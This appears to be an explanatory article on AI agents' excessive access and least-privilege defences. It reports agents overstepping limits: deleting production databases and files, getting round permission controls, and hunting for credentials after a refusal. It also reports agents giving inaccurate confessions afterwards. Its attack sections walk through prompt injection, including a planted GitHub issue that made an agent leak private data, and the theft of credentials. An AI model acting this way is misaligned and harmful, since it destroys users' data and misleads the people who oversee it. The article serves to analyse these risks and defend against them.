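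Crane also blamed Cursor, because its documentation advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. He cited a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its read-only planning mode. Tom's Hardware found no public statement on the PocketOS deletion from either Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS also bears some responsibility, because it kept a long-lived token in a file that the agent could read. Crane maintains that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

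### The agents' confessions

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action without being asked, and "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing" and put the confession in the title of his post. Lemkin's agent had written similar messages, in which it admitted to a "catastrophic failure" and rated the severity of its conduct 95 out of 100.

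The agents' own accounts are weak evidence of why they acted. A language model asked "why did you do that?" generates an answer from the text in its context, which includes its instructions, a log of its actions and the question. It can compare the rules with the log and list the discrepancies, as any reader could. The answer will sound like a recollection whether or not the reasons it gives played any part in the original action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

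The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as worded, didn't cover what it had done. The rule it quoted at greatest length forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", git being the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The agent had sent a request to Railway's API, which is not a git command. The rule's author plainly would not have wanted that request either, but the mismatch is what one would expect if the agent composed its confession to fit an angry question.

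Lemkin's agent was wrong about facts that people could check. It wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback worked. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. Yet press reports relied on the same agent's messages to explain the deletion, saying that it "panicked" after its database queries came back empty.

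The right fix depends on the actual cause. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Clearer labels on volumes might have helped if that was the cause, but they might have made no difference if the agent had confused one identifier with another or had never considered the environment. Anything the agent wrote before sending the request would be better evidence of the cause than a statement it wrote afterwards, though still not a complete record of how the model reached its choice.

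The token's permissions and Railway's handling of the request are much better established. Crane published the command, and Railway confirmed the request and the token's scope. An investigator can therefore work out, without relying on the confession, how the agent was able to delete the database.

### 547 failures reported on GitHub

Three famous cases can't show what usually goes wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the broadest systematic collection so far of coding agent failures during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. It draws on 16,586 issues, which are public bug reports and requests from users, in the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547.

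The researchers gave each failure every label that applied, so the categories overlap. The most common was breaking an explicit instruction, with 221 reports, or 40% of the total. Destructive operations came next with 134, followed by authorization bypasses with 100, or 18%. Data loss was involved in 170 reports, a security breach in 101, and a financial loss in 48.

They rated 326 of the 547 failures, nearly 60%, as high or critical. "High" (176 reports) means severe damage that took extensive manual work to repair, and "critical" (150 reports) means immediate, irreversible harm. Some critical cases were smaller than the PocketOS disaster. In one, an unnecessarily large cloud database cost a developer $2,400 over six months, and in another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

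The 100 authorization bypasses are cases in which an agent got round an explicit control, such as a list of forbidden commands or the edge of a permitted folder. In one example, an agent used a relative file path to leave its assigned directory and edit the code of a separate project. These cases are not a count of over-privileged agents, because an agent with excessive access often doesn't need to bypass anything. At PocketOS, for example, Railway's permissions allowed the request, so there was no such control to get round. Some of the cases most relevant to permission accumulation therefore probably fall under destructive operations instead.

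The study can't separate out cases involving excess permission, because that is not among the seven contributing factors it lists. Most of the factors, such as failure to prioritise instructions and blindness to the importance of security, concern the model's behaviour. Yet when the researchers examined 15 reports in more detail, they attributed 6 to the surrounding software instead of the model, a result they treat as preliminary. They also illustrate some of the factors with agents' own admissions, such as one agent's statement that it had been "taking shortcuts". These admissions deserve the same caution as the confessions to Crane and Lemkin.

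In one report, a user asked an agent to debug part of a web service that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found secrets in a configuration file, and put them into a command that exposed them in an outside service's logs. This closely resembles the PocketOS case, where the agent also responded to a refusal by looking for a credential that would get past it. The study counts 44 reports of leaked secrets, though not all of the leaks happened this way.

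More than 65% of the failures occurred while agents were fixing bugs or handling setup and configuration. Such work usually requires permission to change things, and it often involves errors that an agent can "solve" by deleting whatever causes them. The severity was high or critical in 65% of the reported bug-fixing failures and 68% of those in setup and configuration.

All these figures have a strong selection bias, which Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge. People report failures they can see, and are more likely to do so when the damage is serious. The 60% is therefore the share of severe cases among reported and confirmed failures, and can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how severe a typical failure is. Dividing 547 by 16,586 doesn't give a failure rate either, because 16,586 is the number of reports, many of them about unrelated bugs and feature requests. The study has no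 count of the sessions in which agents worked without incident.

The bias also affects the comparison between tasks. The researchers conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning the agent's freedom to change its surroundings. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But bug fixing may dominate the reports partly because developers so often use agents for it. In their limitations section, the researchers warn against treating the task figures as comparisons of risk.

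The sample relies heavily on a few popular tools, particularly Claude Code, and on public reports, so it would rarely include companies that deal with such accidents privately, as Amazon tried to. The reports end in January 2026, before the release of the model that deleted PocketOS's database, and many don't record which version of a model was involved. The study is most useful for showing that severe failures in ordinary work are numerous and varied, and that Lemkin's experience was far from unique.

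### Later in 2026

Such damage continued with newer models, although the later cases are less well documented. The account of the best-described case, from July 2026, relies on one developer's Reddit post. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and correct the database's structure by itself.

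The agent erased a website's live database while using "migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database to work in, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the live one. The command cleared all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and began rebuilding them from outdated plans. The website was a personal project, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. Searching the agent's commands for the word "delete" would not have caught this one, and its name suggests a harmless comparison.

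In October 2026, an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and was working without supervision. If the reports are accurate, this loss was worse than those at Replit and PocketOS, because the deletion destroyed months of work and left the season unable to air.

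In another case from the autumn, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's own files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A command meant to empty one folder can follow a junction and empty the linked folder too.

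Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in a high number, but its total is about a third of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed from the repositories of just 13 models and tools.

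## What attackers gain from an agent's broad access

Agents deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS without an attacker's involvement. An attacker can exploit the same kind of access by steering the agent with prompt injection, or by stealing its credentials and using them directly. Prompt injection fails if the model ignores the injected text, but someone with a stolen bearer token doesn't need the model.

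### A planted issue on GitHub

The best-known demonstration of steering is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Two researchers at the company, which sells security tools for agents, set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They connected the Claude Desktop app to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. They then posted an issue containing instructions for an agent in the public repository, where anyone on GitHub can post issues.

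After that, the attack needed only an ordinary request from the user, who asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. This was a demonstration account, so no real user lost data.

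A careful user might have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. The agent presented a valid token that covered every repository the user could reach.

The agent was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The stranger who wrote the issue could post in the public repository but couldn't open the private ones. The agent could do both, and GitHub checked the agent's token. In the terms of Surapani and colleagues, the attacker effectively initiated an action that used the user's authority.

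For such cases, David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose text it processes. The rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. On GitHub, the agent would have had only a stranger's permissions once it opened the issue. It could still have summarised the public issues, but it couldn't have read the private repositories. The rule would hinder other jobs, though. An agent asked to fix a bug reported by a stranger would lose its permission to change the code as soon as it read the report.

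GitHub added a narrower protection in August 2025, when it began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for credentials (GitHub, 2025). This can stop an agent from publishing an API key, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary or the travel plan, since neither looks like a key.

Newer models resist known injections better. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a small trial on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data an agent's tools return. An agent running on GPT-5.2 followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, while the attack succeeded 45.7% of the time against an older agent. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and all the runs used the same attack.

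Real attackers can keep adjusting their text until something works. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. When the team refined its attacks against each defence, it got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

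### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

Each permission in the GitHub case was ordinary, but together they formed what *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent, which then reads the private data and sends it out through the external channel. The theft requires all three.

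This is another reason not to judge risk by the number of permissions. Attackers would find it hard to use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that can read 1,000 private documents but sees no text from outsiders and can't send anything out. They could do it much more easily with an agent that has far fewer permissions but can read one private document, browse the web and send email.

The outward channel is often hard to recognise. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can carry data out, even if it is only meant to load an image. A mailbox can supply all three elements by itself, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and sends replies. AI companies fixed almost all the reported vulnerabilities of this kind in their own products, usually by closing the outward channel, but they can't do that for users who connect tools from several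 sources.

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or make a payment may not need to extract any information. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader third property. Its three properties are the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, the ability to reach sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

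Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward the inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove any one of them, at a price:

| Property removed | How the assistant changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
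| Sensitive access | It works in a test environment with no private data | Help with the real inbox |
| Changing state or communicating externally | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

The rule applies to a whole session because text the agent has read stays in its context. Meta does allow an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another partway through. For example, an agent could research a question on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Its context might still contain an injected instruction, but it could not send the internal data out.

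The Rule of Two sets a minimum standard, and an agent that meets it can still do harm. For instance, an agent with no sensitive access could send spam. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege. The PocketOS agent had sensitive access and could change state, but no outsider's text is known to have influenced it, so it could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database.

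### The theft of Drift's tokens

Limits on what an agent may combine in a session offer no protection if someone copies its credentials and uses them elsewhere. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records.

The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm (The Hacker News, 2025). They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the thieves exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August,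 including user details and support cases. They searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The investigators concluded that the thieves' main purpose was to collect such credentials.

Austin Larsen, the report's lead author, told CyberScoop there were over 700 "potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce said a "small number" of customers were affected, and only 22 companies had confirmed an impact when The Hacker News reported on the case in September. The 700 figure is best read as the number of organisations that may have been exposed.

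The thieves used the tokens directly, so they didn't have to deceive Drift's language model. Each customer had approved a connection for its own accounts, but Salesloft held every customer's tokens. Tyler McLellan, another of the investigators, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. A customer that reviewed only its own grant could not have seen that so many tokens were held in one place.

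Larsen and colleagues don't list the tokens' scopes, so it's unclear how much of the access was excessive. A sales agent needs some customer records, but it's hard to see why it would need to export support cases in bulk. The thieves also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but narrow access limited the damage because those tokens couldn't open any other accounts at the same companies.

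Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes clearer examples of excess access in its investigations from 2025. Some integrations that only needed to read logs could have keys that also let them edit or delete stored files. Some attackers had begun to focus on stealing non-human identities from software vendors. But where Mandiant could identify how intruders first got in, stolen credentials accounted for only 9% of cases and compromised third parties for 5%, compared with 32% for software vulnerabilities. Those figures leave out credentials that intruders stole and used once inside.

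### How stolen keys led to more keys in the Nx attack

Later in August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a software build tool. According to Datadog Security Labs, they stole a token for publishing Nx packages on npm and used it to release malicious versions. These versions searched developers' machines for credentials and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories.

GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different credentials from 1,079 machines, counting each public repository that contained a secret as one machine. About half the credentials still worked when it checked. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. Those repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid. About 1,100 working credentials therefore exposed roughly ten times as many. A list of the original tokens' permissions would not have shown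 this, because much of the access they gave came from other keys stored in the repositories they could open.

Most of these credentials belonged to developers, but coding agents on a developer's machine usually have access to the same ones. The attackers also had their malicious code prompt any installed AI tool to look for secrets. The AI tool produced the requested file on only 95 of the 366 systems where this happened. Some tools explicitly refused to help with what looked like credential theft. These refusals gave limited protection because the malicious code was already running on the machine and could search for secrets itself.

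Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal credentials. Ganesan describes a 2026 case known as "Comment and Control", in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running on automated build systems. The agents leaked secrets belonging to the repositories they worked on. Fixing the agent doesn't stop an attacker from using a secret they already have, so the owner has to revoke the credential.

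### What narrow scope can and cannot limit

Narrower access can make injection much less damaging. In AgentDojo tests with the older agent, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* found that allowing only the tools in a plan drawn from the user's request removed about 93% of successful attacks. But at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool the plan left out, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the restriction. Some of the malicious calls also did the same thing as the user's task, so a list of permitted tools couldn't have been used to distinguish them.

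This last problem remains even if the permissions fit the task perfectly. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that injected instructions can still steer an agent toward harmful actions within its permitted scope. Suppose the GitHub user had given the agent a token for the public repository alone and asked it to fix a bug that a stranger had reported. The planted text could no longer expose the private repositories, but it could still influence the code the agent wrote, and a vulnerability added that way might affect everyone who used the program. The user can't take away the permission to write code, because the agent needs it to fix the bug. Similarly, a Drift token restricted to sales leads would still have let the thieves copy the leads.

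Time limits on credentials help more against theft than against injection. The Drift thieves exported data for at least ten days, until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Access tokens that expired after an hour might have ended the theft much sooner, but not if the thieves also had refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. An injected instruction takes effect while the agent is working, when even a short-lived credential is valid. Keys bound to an agent's hardware make a stolen copy useless, but they still work when an attacker is steering the agent. Ganesan, who proposes such keys, acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse any service the agent is allowed to use.

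## The view that ordinary least privilege is the answer

Many of these deletions and thefts depended on access that somebody could have withheld, so one response is that agents need no new theory of security. On this view, an agent is another program with an account, and its failures are familiar access-control failures that known practices fix.

### An agent as another program

Amazon took this position on the Kiro outage when it blamed a misconfigured role, "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool". Least privilege predates AI agents. In its engineering guidance, Google applies the principle to people, automated tasks and individual machines, and rejects giving tools implicit authority. A coding agent that inherits all of its developer's permissions would break that rule.

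*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) takes a similar position. The Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than create a separate discipline.

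Privilege is the first of the five kinds of risk they describe. They use "privilege compromise" to mean that an agent gains more access than its function requires, through a misconfiguration, an overly broad grant or an inherited role, even if no attacker is involved. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about stolen agent identities, particularly when organisations share one key among several agents or never change it.

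Their main example is a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. Each mistake has a conventional remedy, such as narrower permissions, a later review of permissions, or a check on each payment.

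The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however well the agent reasons or evades controls. The protection should therefore last as models improve. An instruction in a prompt offers no such guarantee, and Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) lists relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", among the common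 mistakes.

### Five levels of least privilege

For an agent, least privilege has to cover more than account permissions. Surapani and colleagues divide it into five levels, which are easiest to follow in a single task.

Suppose a hotel guest writes that her booking should start on 13 June instead of 12 June. The hotel's support agent has an account with six tools, which read a booking, change its dates, change the guest's details, cancel it, refund it and delete it. Each tool works on any of the hotel's 10,000 bookings. A sub-agent checks which rooms are free.

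| Level | Question | Limit for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools does the agent see? | Only those for reading a booking and changing its dates |
| Step | Does the current step call for this tool? | The date tool works only after the agent has found the booking and confirmed that a room is free |
| Arguments | Which values may the agent give the tool? | This guest's booking number and a start date of 13 June |
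| Data | How much information comes back? | The dates and room type, without card or passport numbers |
| Sub-agent | What access does the sub-agent receive? | Permission to read room availability, and no access to bookings |

At the start, the agent has up to 60,000 permissions, if each tool on each booking counts as one, as Parkinson and colleagues count them. Hiding four of the tools leaves 20,000, which still allows the agent to change the dates of every booking in the hotel. Also restricting the remaining tools' arguments to one booking leaves two permissions. Surapani and colleagues consider a shorter list of tools a weak control by itself because each remaining tool keeps all its power.

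Limiting the list of tools an agent can see is still worthwhile. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of visible tools as the agent's standing authority, and recommends showing high-risk tools only when the task requires them and someone has authorised their use. But hiding a tool doesn't remove the account's underlying permission, so that has to be removed too. For example, if the agent has a command line and its account can still cancel bookings, it may be able to send the cancellation request directly.

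Software has to do most of the checking at the argument level, since a single request can trigger between 5 and 20 tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a program that protects privacy by intercepting each call after the agent has filled in the arguments and before the tool runs. In the hotel example, it might remove the guest's phone number from a question about free rooms. It is most accurate when a tool's developer has marked the minimum information the tool needs. Without those marks, it relies on the developer's distinction between required and optional fields, but the task may not need every required field.

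The guest's request is also unusually easy to turn into a limit because it contains the exact date. Surapani and colleagues give a harder case, in which a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The task has a $1,500 spending limit, and the agent finds a fare of $847. A payment service can enforce the limit, but the researchers found no standard way to send it the rest of the instruction, so the service can't check whether $847 is the cheapest fare.

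At the last level, the difficulty grows with the number of agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how a main agent splits a task among sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each agent in the chain gives attackers another target. A common rule is that no agent may pass on more access than it holds. This prevents access from growing, but it still allows the main agent to give a sub-agent all of its permissions. Least privilege also requires limiting the sub-agent's permissions to what its smaller task needs.

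### Where the checks belong

Someone also has to decide which part of the system enforces these limits. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check close to the data. The hotel's booking system can verify who owns a booking, but it has no record of what the guest asked for. The software running the agent has her message, but it can't stop a request that reaches the booking system by another route. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several checks.

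Some designs have a second language model set the agent's permissions. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a component called the Data Minimizer is prompted to choose the permitted tools, their parameters and the minimum user data for each query. This is more flexible than a list written in advance, but the limits are only as good as the second model's judgement. That weakens the argument that least privilege works regardless of how a model reasons.

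The service itself also needs checks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report from 10 August about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither action. A member who asks an assistant to book a class has to give it some access to the gym's system, and probably can't narrow that access. So the gym itself has to limit whose bookings a member can change and how early a member can book.

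### The ordinary measures

Most organisations don't need a new product to begin applying these limits. They can start with measures that administrators already use for other software.

Developers give the agent a separate environment, which is a copy of the system with its own data and credentials. The credentials must be separate because an agent working in a test copy can still damage production if it finds a key that works in production, as happened at PocketOS. The six agencies recommend testing agents in an isolated sandbox before using them in production, then expanding their access in phases. They also recommend barriers between agents. In another of their hypothetical examples, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds because little separates them.

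An agent with a read-only role can view records but not change them. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and making repairs, so that an agent investigating a fault doesn't automatically have the power to "fix" it by deleting something. Read-only access can still expose private data. Microsoft also warns that teams commonly widen a "Reader" role once they want the agent to repair the problems it finds.

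Microsoft suggests restricting access by resource, type of data and operation at once. The hotel could issue a fine-grained token that allows reading and editing bookings at one property, but not exporting them or seeing payment records. This token would still allow more than the guest's request requires, but anyone who stole it could not download the customer list in one operation or access the chain's other hotels.

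A **permission boundary** is a fixed limit on what an account may do, whatever permissions anyone grants it later. The account can use only the permissions that administrators have granted and the boundary also allows. Suppose the boundary lets an agent read anything but write only in the test environment. If an engineer then gave the agent permission to delete the production database, it still couldn't do so. This directly defends against permission accumulation, as long as the people who grant permissions can't also change the boundary. The agent must not be able to change either its permissions or the boundary, and the six agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

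In an access review, the account's owner goes through its permissions and removes those it no longer needs. Microsoft recommends regular reviews, and a fresh approval whenever the agent's work changes substantially. It also recommends tools that examine all of an agent's permissions together, to catch dangerous combinations. It suggests that organisations already using agents list them and remove their broad roles over the next 30 to 90 days, before deploying more.

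### Why known practice often fails

The obvious objection is that organisations have had this advice for decades and mostly haven't followed it. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) is a fairly hard test of this objection because it covers programs that do the same work every time, so an engineer can work out their needs in advance. It compared the permissions developers had granted to 789 serverless applications, which a cloud provider runs on demand, with the permissions the applications required, and found excess in 47.7% of them. The rest had no excess by this measure, so least privilege is achievable for some software, but developers often failed to apply it even to these fixed programs.

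The pressure to get work moving again is part of the explanation. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* examined what administrators do when a system denies a legitimate request. In 38.1% of the cases, their fix introduced a security misconfiguration, often because they had misunderstood the cause and were working by trial and error. An agent that tries many approaches to a task will probably be denied access more often than a fixed program, which gives administrators more chances to make the same mistake.

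Better discipline would reduce these errors, but it would not solve the problem Parkinson and colleagues raised, that a general-purpose agent's needs keep changing. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that static controls can block access that a task needs while allowing unrelated access to sensitive material. If the hotel's next guest wants a refund, the agent with two tools can't help, but it can still change dates, which this guest doesn't need.

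A role designed for a job title doesn't solve this either. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. An administrator could create a separate role for every combination, but just five values for each of the four factors would require 625 roles. Software can instead evaluate the factors at each request. This is also an established technique, but it requires trustworthy information about the request's purpose, and often the only source for that is the model the check is supposed to control.

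Even if an agent satisfies all five levels on every call, it can still draw conclusions that nobody authorised. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that legitimately reads a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, then combines them to infer relationships that none of these sources discloses. They compared seven security requirements with ten families of existing mechanisms and found that limits on such combined knowledge had the weakest coverage, with no family offering more than a partial solution.

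Even supporters of this view go beyond fixed permissions. The six agencies concede that static checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, and they recommend checking authorisation at each request and issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Amazon's peer review after the Kiro outage adds a second person's check on the use of a broad permission but doesn't narrow the permission.

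The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks also counts against the claim that known practice is enough. If ordinary access control could make agents safe for sensitive work, organisations would need to apply it properly rather than keep agents out of that work. The agencies explain that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, and that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly. Their guidance therefore strongly supports least privilege as a necessary measure but gives much less support to the idea that it is sufficient, at least for the critical systems where they say agents are increasingly used.

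### Removing the worst powers first

A defender of ordinary least privilege can accept most of this and still argue that perfect scoping was never the goal. Some permissions allow far more damage than others, and agents rarely need the most dangerous ones. *Permissions on the Loose* found that 18.8% of the applications, about 148, had unnecessary permissions that could allow privilege escalation, where whoever controls the program uses its permissions to gain further powers. It also found 12 applications that could interfere with security defences but never used this ability. Developers should be able to remove such permissions with almost no loss of function, even if they leave every smaller excess in place.

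Suppose an agent has 100 permissions. Misuse of any one of 95 could cost at most $1,000, while misuse of any of the other five could cost $1 million. If the administrator removes only those five, the agent keeps 95% of its permissions, but the greatest total loss falls by about 98%, from $5,095,000 to $95,000. If the agent needs one of the five once a month, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to do that step by hand, the restriction adds four hours of work a year. These figures are invented, but the pattern will be similar for any agent with a few very dangerous permissions that it rarely needs.

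The administrator can do this without predicting every task, by identifying powers that hardly any task should need, such as deleting production databases and their backups, changing the agent's own permissions, erasing logs, or exporting all customer records. A permission boundary can then exclude those powers permanently. The main practical difficulty is finding every other route to them, such as forgotten keys.

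A permission that looks harmless can also do serious damage if an agent uses it many times. An agent that can change the dates of any booking could ruin a hotel's summer bookings by applying one mistaken correction 10,000 times. A limit on how many bookings it may change in an hour would help, and is about as easy to set as a ban on deletion.

The argument is weakest where an agent's job requires dangerous permissions. An agent that restructures databases sometimes has to delete tables, and one that pays suppliers has to move money. An administrator can restrict the first to certain databases and the second to known suppliers and modest sums. But under a fixed grant, the agent, or anyone who steals its credentials, can use the remaining permissions at any time, including the many hours when the agent has nothing to delete or pay.

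## The view that access should be granted only for the task and then withdrawn

With just-in-time access, an agent has a permission only while it needs it for a task. An agent that spends ten minutes a day paying suppliers would get its payment permission when a payment was due and lose it after paying. It would hold the permission for less than 1% of the day instead of all day.

No fixed set of permissions fits an agent whose tasks vary, so supporters of this approach attach permissions to the task instead of the agent. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines three limits: a ceiling for the agent's role, a classifier that judges what the current task needs, and a ban on dangerous combinations. For coding agents, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that permission to fix a failing test not include permission to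 change the pipeline that builds the software, and that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation.

### How a just-in-time grant works

Suppose a guest asks the hotel for a refund of €180 on one booking. A just-in-time grant would take seven steps:

1. The agent's software asks an issuer, a separate program that hands out credentials, for permission to refund €180 on that booking.
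2. The issuer checks the request against a written policy. For example, the policy might allow support agents to refund up to €200, but only to the card that paid.
3. If the policy requires a person's approval, the issuer asks for it. Here it might ask a manager about any refund above €200.
4. The issuer creates a token that works for this refund only and expires in ten minutes.
5. The agent presents the token to the payment system, which checks it and makes the refund.
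6. The token expires, or the agent gives it up early.
7. The issuer logs the request, the approval and the use of the token.

Parts of this approach already exist. GitHub lets an app obtain tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identities of both the agent and the user. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call.

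*CreepScope* (2026) points out that least privilege also depends on how long a grant lasts, so checking each call isn't enough. A system could check every refund correctly and still leave the refund permission in place for months after the last one.

The issuer needs lasting permission to refund any booking, so this arrangement moves standing access from the agent to the issuer. That is an improvement if the issuer is a small program that never reads guests' emails. But an attacker who broke into the issuer would gain all the access it can grant, much as the Drift thieves found many customers' tokens in one place. A short grant also limits only when an agent can do damage. An agent with ten minutes of access can still complete a deletion that takes nine seconds.

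### Deriving permission from the user's own words

The hotel's token names one booking and one amount, whereas an OAuth scope covers a whole kind of operation, such as making transfers. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that narrower scopes can't solve this problem, because there are too many combinations of recipient and amount, and some amounts aren't known until the agent is working. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account without stating the amount.

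The PAuth system treats the user's request as the authorisation. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program, from which ordinary software extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect. Citi reports the balance, say $1,200, in a signed record that the agent can't alter. Chase divides this by four and accepts a transfer of $300 to the user's Citi account. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

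Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. It let the agent complete all 100 without interrupting the user. It also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task, such as by changing the recipient or skipping a budget check. Because 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, approving one request saved the user from checking several intermediate values. Translating a request cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and each service involved pays this separately.

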